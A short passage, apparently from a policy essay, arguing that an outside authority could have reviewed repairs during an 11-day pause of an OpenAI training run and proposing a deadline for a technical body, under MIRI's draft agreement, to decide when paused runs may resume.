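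An outside authority could realistically have taken part in the decision to restart. It could hardly have assembled a council in the 30 minutes OpenAI's staff had to judge the alert, but it could have checked the repairs during the 11-day pause. MIRI's agreement already has the technical body decide when a paused run may continue. A deadline for that decision, perhaps a week after the operator reports its repairs, would keep the body's staff from turning a pause into a permanent ban.
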